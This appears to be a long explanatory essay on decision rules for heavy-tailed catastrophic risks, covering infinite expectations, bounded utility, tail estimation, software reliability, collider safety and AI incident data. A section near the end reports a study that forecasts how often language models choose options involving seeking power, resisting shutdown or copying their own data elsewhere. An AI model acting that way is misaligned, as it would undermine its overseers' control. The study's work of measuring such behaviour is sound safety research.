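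Colyvan proposed a more powerful comparison in *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008). It subtracts the harm under one option from the harm under the other for each way events could turn out, then averages the differences. For A and B, the difference is zero on heads and a St Petersburg harm on tails. The average is infinite, so B is infinitely better, and remains so even if choosing it causes three certain deaths, or a million. Colyvan's original version required a finite average, but Meacham extends it to infinite ones in *Difference Minimizing Theory*. When two options differ by exactly one death in every case, their relative expectation is one death.

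The theory gives no ranking if the two options depend on different coins. Suppose policy D causes a second, independent St Petersburg harm but always spares one of its victims. A's harm may be greater or smaller than D's by any amount, and the expected excess and expected shortfall are both infinite. The theory also applies only when the choice does not change the probabilities of events, which excludes many safety measures, since their purpose is to make an accident less likely.

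Meacham fixes both faults by comparing outcomes of equal rank. He orders each option's outcomes from worst to best, subtracts one option's outcome from the other's at each percentile, and averages the differences. By this method, D is better than A by exactly one death. The table compares the four methods.

| Choice | Dominance | Stochastic dominance | Relative expectation | Comparison by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
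| A or B | B | B | B | B |
| A or B with one certain death | no ranking | B | B | B |
| A or B with three certain deaths | no ranking | no ranking | B | B |
| A or D | no ranking | D | no ranking | D |
| Pasadena game or nothing | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |

Comparison by rank cannot settle the last row because the differences between the Pasadena game and nothing are the game's own payoffs. For this case, Meacham uses a method from Kenny Easwaran, who leaves out gains and losses larger than some limit and then raises the limit. As the limit rises, the Pasadena game's value approaches 0.69. Another attempt to patch relative expectations, *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, amends the theory so that it extends expected utility without contradicting it. Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, judged that neither relative expectations nor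 a rival theory by Paul Bartha solves every problem of this kind.

### A future that resembles the Pasadena game

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the long-term future may be a gamble of the same kind as the Pasadena game. He concedes that a person might reasonably give a probability of zero to a stranger offering the game itself.

In Wilkinson's model, life spreads to places so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts them off from one another. Each isolated cluster has some chance of founding another and some chance of dying out. If these chances are equal, the expected number of clusters stays constant, so its sum over endless time is infinite, even though every cluster will eventually die out. If life in these clusters might be either good or bad on average, the expected benefits and expected harms are both infinite, and the expected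 value of the future is undefined. Wilkinson uses a simpler distribution with the same property, which he calls the *Aquila game*.

Wilkinson says his argument needs only a small probability that physics allows endless growth and that no single catastrophe could destroy every cluster at once. That probability is enough to leave every present choice without an expected value, so citing a limit answers the argument only for someone who is certain of that limit.

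Wilkinson then tests the proposed repairs on simplified decisions. Saving a child today, without changing the prospects for the distant future, adds one life to every outcome. Comparison by rank handles this correctly. But it fails in the case that matters most to people who want to prevent extinction. If a policy raises the chance that humanity survives to play the Aquila game from 50% to 60%, the differences at equal rank are infinite in both directions, so the method gives no ranking.

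Easwaran's earlier proposal, *weak expectations*, does no better here. It values a gamble at the amount its average payoff would almost certainly be close to after enough repetitions. That amount is 0.69 for the Pasadena game, but the Aquila game has no such amount because its average payoff remains widely spread however many times it is played.

Wilkinson finds that *invariant value* works in all his test cases. To calculate it, one cuts off equal slices of probability at the best and worst ends of the distribution, takes the expectation of what is left, and finds the limit as the slices shrink to zero. The unskewed Aquila game is symmetric around zero, so every trimmed version has an expectation of zero, and the limit is also zero. To compare two options, one trims the differences between their outcomes of equal rank in the same way.

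Wilkinson discusses two weaknesses of the method. It violates *independence*, the axiom that mixing each of two options with the same third option should not change which is better. Trimming equal slices may also be arbitrary, since someone could trim the good end twice as fast as the bad end. He replies that only equal slices give every symmetric gamble its central value.

Invariant value also gives extreme priority to the distant future. If the future is more likely to be good than bad, even the slightest increase in the probability of reaching it outweighs saving any finite number of lives today. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value has this consequence. He adds that invariant value might also fail under more complicated models of the future, which would strengthen the case for giving up risk neutrality.

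### From a sure harm to a long shot

Expected values give priority to tiny increases in probability, and *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) derives a similar conclusion from a chain of small steps.

A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. She dies that night, after 50,000 exchanges have left her with a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10²¹.

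The same chain can be built with harms. A 99.9% chance of 10 years of suffering seems worse than one year for certain, and a slightly smaller chance of 100 years seems worse still. If every step makes the prospect worse, a tiny chance of 10^50,000 years of suffering is worse than one year for certain.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects must have at least one of three features:

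- *Recklessness*: any sure benefit, however large, is worse than an arbitrarily tiny chance of some larger finite benefit.
- *Timidity*: at some point in the chain, a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the benefit, however great.
- *Intransitivity*: one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the benefit can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. A finite number of slight falls leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If the ranking is transitive, the prospect at the end of this chain is better than the one at the start, so the theory is reckless.

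Maximizing expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Giving up transitivity avoids both, but a person with circular preferences may pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with what she started with. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option to others, though they accept that their argument could reasonably make someone more confident in rejecting transitivity.

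The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for a complete theory. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, he argues that people can stop using decision theory when it leads to paradox, as they managed without it for most of history. On this view, the woman can accept a few exchanges and then refuse. But a government that has to choose a vaccine gets no guidance on where to stop.

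### The price of recklessness

Recklessness conflicts with dominance even without expected values. For any benefit, a reckless theory implies that there is a second benefit so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. Beckstead and Thomas show that a gamble with a 1/2 chance of the second benefit, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on is better than every one of its possible outcomes. A reckless theory must therefore violate one of two plausible principles. The first is that if one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than that other prospect. The second is that if one prospect never turns out worse than another, it is at least as good.

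Recklessness also leads to what they call *infinity obsession*, the preference for any chance of an infinite benefit over any finite benefit. In their example, a future society has reached the limits of technology and is almost sure that an infinite benefit is impossible. If it were reckless, it would spend nearly all its resources on research into infinite benefits instead of building a finite utopia, and would never become certain enough to stop.

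Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs traced the trouble with St Petersburg gambles to the fact that no single outcome equals them in value. Someone who minimizes unbounded expected harm judges a St Petersburg gamble with deaths as the stakes to be worse than any finite number of deaths. Adding infinitely bad outcomes to the scale doesn't supply a match, because the gamble always ends in a finite number of deaths and so is better than any of those outcomes.

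Someone who prefers any finite harm to one with infinite expected harm can foreseeably make things worse. Suppose he must accept one of two independent St Petersburg harms. He considers them equally bad and picks the first. A friend then tells him that the second would kill 64 people. Because 64 is finite, he now prefers the second harm and would accept 100 extra deaths to switch. He would do the same whatever number the friend reported. He therefore ends up with the second harm plus 100 deaths, which is worse than choosing the second harm at the outset, so he would have done better to refuse the information.

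Russell and Isaacs rule this out by extending Savage's sure-thing principle to infinitely many events. Under their version, if one option is better than another whichever of infinitely many possible facts turns out to be true, it should also be better before anyone knows which is true. Bounded utilities satisfy this condition, which is close to the dominance condition in Christiano's impossibility results. The preferences behind the St Petersburg paradox violate it.

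### Bounded utility

If no outcome counts as worse than 8 billion deaths, the one-in-a-trillion chance of a St Petersburg harm adds less than 0.008 deaths to the expected harm of either vaccine. The government can then choose by comparing 10 deaths with 10,000. Under the same limit, policy B has exactly half the expected harm of policy A. If a person's utility has both an upper and a lower limit, the Pasadena game also has an ordinary expected value for them.

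Near the limit, however, further harm hardly matters. Consider two policies whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. Under the first, 8 billion people die on heads and one person dies on tails. Under the second, 10¹⁶ people die on heads and nobody dies on tails. If harm is capped at the value of 8 billion deaths, the second policy is better, because it saves one life on tails and the additional deaths on heads are given no weight. Beckstead and Thomas regard such extreme risk-seeking about very bad outcomes as especially implausible. A physical ceiling on deaths would make the example impossible, but the limit here is on value and applies however many deaths are possible.

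Bounded value also makes present choices depend on distant events. If enough suffering has already occurred in remote galaxies to bring the total close to the limit, preventing suffering on Earth has almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas add an example in which a very good society is nearly certain that its past was also good. If total value is already close to its upper limit, a benefit for everyone alive barely raises it. Although the bound is intended to discourage long shots, it can then favor a smaller benefit for a few people that arrives only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true.

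People who are unsure whether value is bounded may not be able to rely on a bound. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who divides her confidence among several theories, each with its own utility function, and who ranks prospects by expected utility overall. If she also prefers an option whenever no theory ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher, a theorem by John Harsanyi implies that her own utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with positive weights. If one of those functions is unbounded, so is the sum. Having 1% confidence in an unbounded theory then makes her as reckless in principle as having complete confidence in it, although the stakes must be larger. Philosophers who think people should follow the theory they find most probable avoid this result.

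### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas name Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton as recent defenders of the idea. It appeals because it lets someone dismiss Pascal's mugger without putting any limit on value.

The simplest version fails because almost any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a flood is certain to happen but could unfold in ten million equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of one in ten million, which is below the threshold, so someone applying the rule would ignore all of them and therefore ignore the flood.

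Beckstead and Thomas therefore construct a better version, *tail discounting*. It sets aside the worst and best ends of the distribution, each with a total probability equal to the threshold, and uses them only to break ties. How the flood is described no longer matters, because the rule trims outcomes by severity. With a threshold of 1/1,024, policy A has an expected harm of about 10 deaths and policy B about 4.5. With a threshold of about one in a million, A's expected harm rises to about 20.

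The threshold has a much larger effect when the tail is heavier. For the disaster in which the chance of killing more than x people is x^(−0.5), with no upper limit on deaths, the trimmed expectation is roughly one divided by the threshold, or about 1,000 deaths at a threshold of one in a thousand and a million deaths at one in a million. Both expectations are finite, but the analyst's choice of threshold in effect determines their size.

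The rule is also extremely timid close to the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a percent. A gamble with a probability just above the threshold can still outweigh any sure benefit. The results also depend on how one divides up the decisions. A danger with an annual probability of one in two million is below a threshold of one in a million every year, but over a century its probability is about one in 20,000.

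### Stochastic dominance with background risk

Stochastic dominance by itself is too weak for ordinary decisions. It does not rank the certain loss of one life against a 50% chance of losing 1,000, because the gamble might kill nobody. Christian Tarsney has argued that it ranks far more options once people account for their other uncertainties. The options are then compared by the total value of the world, and uncertainty about the rest of the world can keep the gamble's chance of killing nobody from preventing a ranking.

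A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose the harm from all other sources is uncertain and unaffected by the choice, and that its probability density falls exponentially on both sides of its centre, with a scale of b deaths. Accepting a certain loss of s lives, in order to avoid a probability p of losing a larger number x, then gives a stochastically better total if and only if

p ≥ (1 − e^(−s/b)) / (1 − e^(−x/b)).

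If b is much larger than s and x, the right-hand side is close to s/x, and the condition is nearly the same as comparing expected harms. With b = 10,000, s = 1 and x = 1,000, p must be at least 0.105%, compared with 0.1% under expected harm. But however large x becomes, the rule never requires sacrificing one life when p is below about 0.01%, so people may ignore very improbable harms of any size.

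Stochastic dominance can also settle some choices involving a harm with an infinite expectation. With the same background, the certain loss of one life is stochastically better than a chance p of a St Petersburg harm only if p is at least about 7.5%. Below that, stochastic dominance permits either choice, whereas minimizing expected harm would require sacrificing the life at any probability above zero.

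These figures depend on the assumed background. If its scale were 10 billion deaths instead of 10,000, the probability at which people could ignore a threat to one life would fall from about one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion. An analyst would therefore have to estimate how uncertain the rest of the world is to judge a local danger. Beckstead and Thomas criticize timid theories for a similar dependence on remote events. Tarsney's approach makes uncertainty about those events relevant even if nobody can affect them.

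### Judging by the worst distribution

The rules so far assume that someone can supply one probability distribution. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for choosing with a set of distributions. Under their rule, a person finds each option's highest expected harm across the set, then chooses the option for which it is lowest. The rule explains why people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn. If the set includes every possible mix of balls, the lowest chance of winning is zero with the unknown urn and one half with the known one.

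The procedure that had run for 80 trials without an accident illustrates the rule. The four priors that gave an answer put the expected loss in the next trial at 12, 6, 1.4 and 0.5 lives. Suppose a safeguard would remove the risk but cause 5 deaths. With all four priors in the set, the highest expected loss without the safeguard is 12 lives, so the rule favours the safeguard. If an analyst removes the first two priors, the highest expected loss is 1.4 lives and the rule rejects the safeguard. In both cases, the only prior that affects the choice is the most pessimistic one the analyst is willing to include.

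Worst-case choice fails when expected harms are infinite. If even one distribution under consideration gives every option an infinite expected harm, all the options have the same worst case, however implausible that distribution is. Policies A and B then tie again, and we need dominance to choose between them.

### Choosing an option that is good enough

Planners facing deep uncertainty sometimes use *robust satisficing*, which means setting a standard for the outcome and looking for an option that meets it under as wide a range of assumptions as possible. If the standard for the next trial is an expected loss of no more than 5 lives, running the trial without the safeguard meets it under two of the four priors. Running it with the safeguard results in the loss of exactly 5 lives, which meets the standard under all four.

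The standard need not involve an expectation, so it can work when every expectation is infinite. A planner might require that the chance of killing more than 1,000 people be no higher than one in 1,000. Policy A fails because its chance is one in 512, and policy B passes because its chance is one in 1,024.

Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad have examined whether robust satisficing is a sound norm for long-term policy or only a convenient practice. One of their concerns is that it may rely on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. For example, counting how many of the four priors an option passes under looks much like giving each prior a weight of one quarter. If the analyst added ten more priors close to the uniform one, running the trial without the safeguard would pass under two of fourteen, even though the procedure had not changed.

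They also ask why anyone should settle for an option that is good enough when a better one is available. If the planner allows a chance of one in 500 of killing more than 1,000 people, A and B both pass, and the standard gives no reason to choose B. Adding dominance as a second rule selects B in that case, but it does not settle the choice between A and B with three certain deaths, because both still pass the standard and neither dominates.

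## Can data show how heavy the tail is?

The tail exponent determines whether an expected harm is finite and how much a ceiling or trimming rule changes it. Many disputes over decision rules would matter less if data could establish the exponent. But when a tail is heavy, the outcomes that contribute most to the mean are so rare that a typical record contains few or none.

### Half of the mean from one draw in a thousand

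Suppose harm is at least 1, has no upper limit, and exceeds any x above 1 with probability x^(−1.1). The mean is again the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities. The part from 0 to 1 contributes 1, and the integral of x^(−1.1) from 1 to infinity contributes 1/0.1 = 10, so the mean is 11 times the minimum. If the probability is x^(−α) instead, with α above 1, the mean is α/(α − 1) times the minimum.

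One draw in 1,000 exceeds about 534, the level h at which h^(−1.1) = 1/1,000. Above h, the distribution has the same shape with h as its minimum, so outcomes there average 11h, or about 5,870. Because they occur once in 1,000 draws, they contribute 5.87 to the mean of 11, or 53%. In general, the top fraction q of outcomes contributes a share q^((α−1)/α) of the mean (Taleb and Douady, 2014, *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*).

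An analyst with 1,000 observations has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of having seen nothing above 534. Samples with no outcome above 534 average about 5.1, less than half the true mean of 11. Across all samples of 1,000, the median sample average is about 6, and only about one sample in eleven has an average above the true mean. Those few contain a very large outcome, and their averages can be far too high. With a million observations, the median is still only about 8.4, and bringing it within 10% of the true mean would take roughly 15 billion observations.

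Taleb and Douady found the same bias when they simulated estimates of the share of the total that comes from the top 1% of outcomes. With an exponent of 1.1, the true share is 65.8%, but the average estimate was 40.5% in samples of 1,000 and only 60.7% in samples of 100 million. They warn that such a measure tends to rise as data accumulate, even if nothing has changed. Similarly, a rising average in a record of disasters is weak evidence that the world has become more dangerous.

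### Fitting the tail

An analyst can estimate the exponent and calculate the mean from it instead of averaging the data. A common procedure, the Hill estimator, has three steps.

1. Choose a threshold u and keep only the *exceedances*, the k observations above it.
2. For each exceedance x, calculate ln(x/u). If the tail is a power law, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α.
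3. Divide one by their average. The result is the estimate of α, and its standard error is about α/√k.

This can work without knowledge of the whole distribution because of a result from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails. For most familiar distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This family covers power-law tails, exponential tails and tails that end at a maximum. Its shape parameter, the *extreme value index*, is 1/α for a power law, so the mean is finite only if the index is below 1.

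The method assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the threshold is far enough out for the limiting shape to hold. Raising the threshold makes this more plausible but leaves fewer exceedances. Above all, the method assumes that the fitted curve continues beyond the largest observation, where there are no data to check it.

As the exponent approaches 1, small errors in it have enormous effects on the mean.

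| Tail exponent | Mean, as a multiple of the minimum | Share of the mean from the top 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 10% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 32% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 53% |
| 1.05 | 21 | 72% |
| 1.01 | 101 | 93% |
| 1 or less | infinite | undefined |

A tail index estimate of 1.1 from 100 exceedances has a standard error of 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.32. The mean of the exceedances is about 4 times the threshold if the index is 1.32, and infinite if it is 0.88. An analyst needs about 480 exceedances for an estimate of 1.1 to be two standard errors above 1. If only the top 5% of observations exceed the threshold, that requires nearly 10,000 observations. Cirillo and Taleb's record of pandemics had 72.

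Averaging over uncertainty about the exponent α makes the mean infinite if values of 1 or below have any weight. Even if those values are ruled out, the average of α/(α − 1) is infinite when the density for α stays positive just above 1, as with 1/k and hazard rates near zero.

In simulations, *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) found that estimates of the extreme value index were good at detecting that a tail was heavy but poor at measuring how heavy. With 10,000 draws, the better of two estimators could not reliably rank distributions by the heaviness of their tails. The other estimator sometimes classified heavy-tailed data as light-tailed.

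A popular graph, the *mean excess plot*, can also mislead. It shows the average amount by which outcomes above a threshold exceed it. For a power law with α above 1, the points should lie on a rising straight line. If α is 1 or below, the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold, but any sample still produces a finite curve. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (Klar, 2023) therefore proposes a replacement based on a quantity that exists for every distribution.

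Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing extremes. *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values* (2017) describes a test on samples of 500 draws with an exponent of 0.5, from which the 50 largest values had been deleted. Its method estimated the number of deleted values accurately, and gave an estimate close to zero when nothing was missing. The method can help when records of the largest events have been lost, but not when the records are complete and a great disaster happened not to occur in the period they cover.

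### No failures in n trials

Many dangers have no recorded events. A Bayesian estimate then depends heavily on the prior, as it did for the procedure with 80 accident-free trials. The *rule of three* avoids a prior by setting a limit instead of an estimate. After n trials without an event, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/n.

The rule comes from finding the probability p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events in n trials. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They credit it to Hanley and give it for n above 30. For 80 trials, the upper limit on p is 3.75%.

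Multiplying this limit by the size of the harm does not give an expected harm. If an accident would kill 1,000 people, the product is about 37 deaths per trial. That is three times the figure from a uniform prior, and the same record is compatible with a probability of zero. Adding up limits exaggerates the risk further, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each of which has passed 1,000 tests. The ten limits of 0.3% add up to 3%, but if every part failed 0.3% of the time, the chance of ten clean records would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

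To bring the limit down to one in a billion, a tester needs three billion trials without a failure.

### Littlewood and Strigini on very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem for decades. Civil aviation rules call for fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that testing could not show that complex software was this reliable.

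They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and a flat prior on it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting at least another t hours is then

t₀/(t₀ + t),

as under Gott's rule, so the median further wait equals the time already tested. Showing that the median time to failure is 10⁹ hours therefore takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

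A more confident prior shortens the test, but most of the confidence in the result then comes from the prior. In one example, the software must have a median time to failure of a million hours, and the testers have time for only 1,000 hours of testing. A gamma prior with a shape of 0.11 is enough to reach the target, but before any testing it already gives the software a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. Other priors start lower, such as one with a shape of about 0.1 that starts at 25%, but only by assuming that half of all such systems fail within the first 1,000 hours and that half of the rest last a million. In both cases, the crucial belief about what happens after the test comes from the prior.

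Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.7-fold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

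They considered other sources of confidence and found that each had its own limit:

- **A good track record.** If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another success at only 11/12.
- **Several versions of a program.** Two versions that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Experiments found a much smaller gain, partly because the same difficult inputs tend to defeat both.
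- **Mathematical proof.** A proof covers a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not by the several orders of magnitude required. One response is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors were never to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

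In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the argument of their earlier paper but rejected a common reading of it, that no software can be shown to be better than some fixed figure such as 10⁻⁴. The limit varies with the system and the evidence. Fast computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, but after billions of simulated hours, the main doubt is whether the test equipment would have recognized a failure.

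### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Scientists often put a very low probability on a disaster by calculating it from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is the probability of the disaster given that the argument behind it is sound. The calculation is then the same as for the engineer who was 80% confident in an analysis. With X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument,

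P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the estimated risk of a disaster in a report is one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance in that case, the possible flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the reported risk.

One in a thousand is a cautious figure for serious errors. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors can arise in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

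Their main case is the particle collider. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State began work, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, reasoning that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. But the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

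The first analysis was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as good evidence that such disasters are rare. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected calculation put the upper bound on the risk even lower, at 10⁻¹² per year. The mistake turned out to be harmless, but the experts who relied on the first analysis could not have known that it would be.

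For the larger collider at CERN near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. With 6.5 billion people alive, an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives requires the second term to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this bound without a further argument. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind the CERN safety analysis spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the first term leaves the second unchanged.

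Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about the argument behind a one-in-a-billion risk estimate will usually raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher, though it could in principle lower it. Independent arguments reduce this doubt but never remove it, and the CERN analysis offered three, each of which still applied if the previous one failed. Even if there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues' own reasoning is wrong, they say, the estimate should rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

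The size of the correction depends on the probability of disaster given a flaw, which they admit is the hardest number to estimate. If a safety argument is flawed, the reader is left with whatever probability seemed reasonable without it. If that was one in a million, the total in the first example is only two in a billion, so the correction does not swamp the calculated risk. The formula therefore shows that a calculation cannot by itself establish a risk as low as one in a billion, but it doesn't show that the risk is higher.

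### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A company may test a language model on 1,000 requests and then serve billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, tries to predict failures at the scale of deployment from tests at the smaller scale.

A test with no failures normally gives little more than the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate. Jones and colleagues learned more by measuring near misses. The same request can produce different answers, so each request has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A request with a 1% chance of eliciting dangerous instructions usually passes a single test, but it is much more worrying than one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

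The method converts each elicitation probability p into the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that the logarithm of the fraction of requests above a given score should fall linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Suppose the top request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the top one in 1,000 has 1%. Extending the line gives 4.6% for the top one in 10,000 and 13% for the top one in 100,000.

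In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers drew samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and used them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The table compares their method with a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores in the sample.

| | Extreme-value method | Log-normal fit |
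|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest probability, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in how often requests pass a danger threshold, in powers of ten | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |

The log-normal fit did worse because ordinary requests provide little information about the most dangerous ones. The extreme-value method came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability in 72% of cases. However, its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

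A second experiment used 100,000 sets of background instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. When the probability of choosing the bad option never exceeded 0.5 under any instructions in the sample, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended use.

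The tests covered at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 requests to a billion covers six. Each forecast rests on ten data points, so it can change considerably from one sample to the next. The forecasts also depend on requests after release resembling those in the test, although attackers adapt to a model and users find new purposes for it. Tail fitting commonly relies on the same assumptions, that the distribution stays the same and that a straight line continues past the data.

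### What AI incident records measure

Fitting a tail to past harm from AI requires a number for the harm of each incident, such as deaths or money lost. The main databases mostly lack such numbers. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from a tracker run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each incident has severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, split into direct, indirect and inferred effects. The paper found that the ratings were most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms.

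The ratings are ordinal, so they rank incidents by severity without showing how much worse one is than another. The ranking alone therefore can't determine a tail exponent. The same data may have a thin tail if the most severe category is 10 times as bad as the mildest, or a very heavy one if it is a million times as bad.

The same difficulty arises in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which covers self-driving vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025. Of these, 96% were negligible or minor. Only three counted as "substantial", and each received a weight of 10 by assumption. Even with exact harm figures, an exponent estimated from three exceedances would have a standard error of 58% of the estimate. An estimate of 1.1 would therefore be compatible with either a mean near the minimum or an infinite mean.

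*RiskNet* (2026) reports that the number of news reports per AI incident follows a power law with an exponent of about 2.53, based on a collection of 264,700 reports. A minor failure by a famous product may attract more coverage than a fatal one in a factory, so the exponent describes media attention rather than harm.

Reporting may distort a severity tail. The AI Incident Database, a widely used public collection, accepts alleged harms and near misses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes systematic underreporting of AI harms. The recorded tail will look heavier than the true one if minor incidents go unreported more often than serious ones, and lighter if companies conceal the serious ones.

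### Catastrophes without precedent

Better severity data would help estimate the harm from incidents like those already on record. Suppose, for illustration, that AI incidents killed at least one person 100 times a year and that the deaths followed a power law. An incident that killed 8 billion people would then be expected about once every 80 million years if the tail exponent were 1, and about once every 900 years if it were 0.5. A few hundred well-measured incidents could distinguish those two exponents. But the extrapolation would still span nearly ten orders of magnitude and assume that the causes of traffic accidents also cause extinction, only less often.

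The Anthropic method has different limits. It needs a behaviour defined in advance, representative requests, and a way to recognize the behaviour. It forecasts how often a model will produce dangerous instructions, but the harm also depends on whether anyone follows them and what stops the damage from spreading. A new model, or a group of models acting together over weeks, may behave in ways that no request in the sample could elicit.

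The two-term formula shows how much this could matter. If the extrapolation is sound, the illustrative risk is one in 80 million a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the worst disasters arise in some other way, and that their probability is then one in 10,000 a year. This possibility adds one in a million a year, about 80 times the extrapolated risk. The record of past incidents contains almost no evidence about either the 1% or the one in 10,000.

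## How do estimates of AI catastrophe handle uncertainty about the probability?

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting earlier ones, so published estimates rest on judgement. Researchers have surveyed large numbers of AI scientists, questioned smaller panels of forecasters, and multiplied the estimated probabilities of the steps leading to a catastrophe. All three methods give widely varying answers. For a single event with a fixed harm, expected harm depends only on the mean probability, but many published figures are medians or other summaries that can be several times lower than the mean.

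### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, runs one of the largest surveys. It published the fourth round in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

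The most quoted question is how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest round, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. In the 2023 round, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled while the mean rose by only 13%, so estimates of expected harm based on the median will change much more than those based on the mean.

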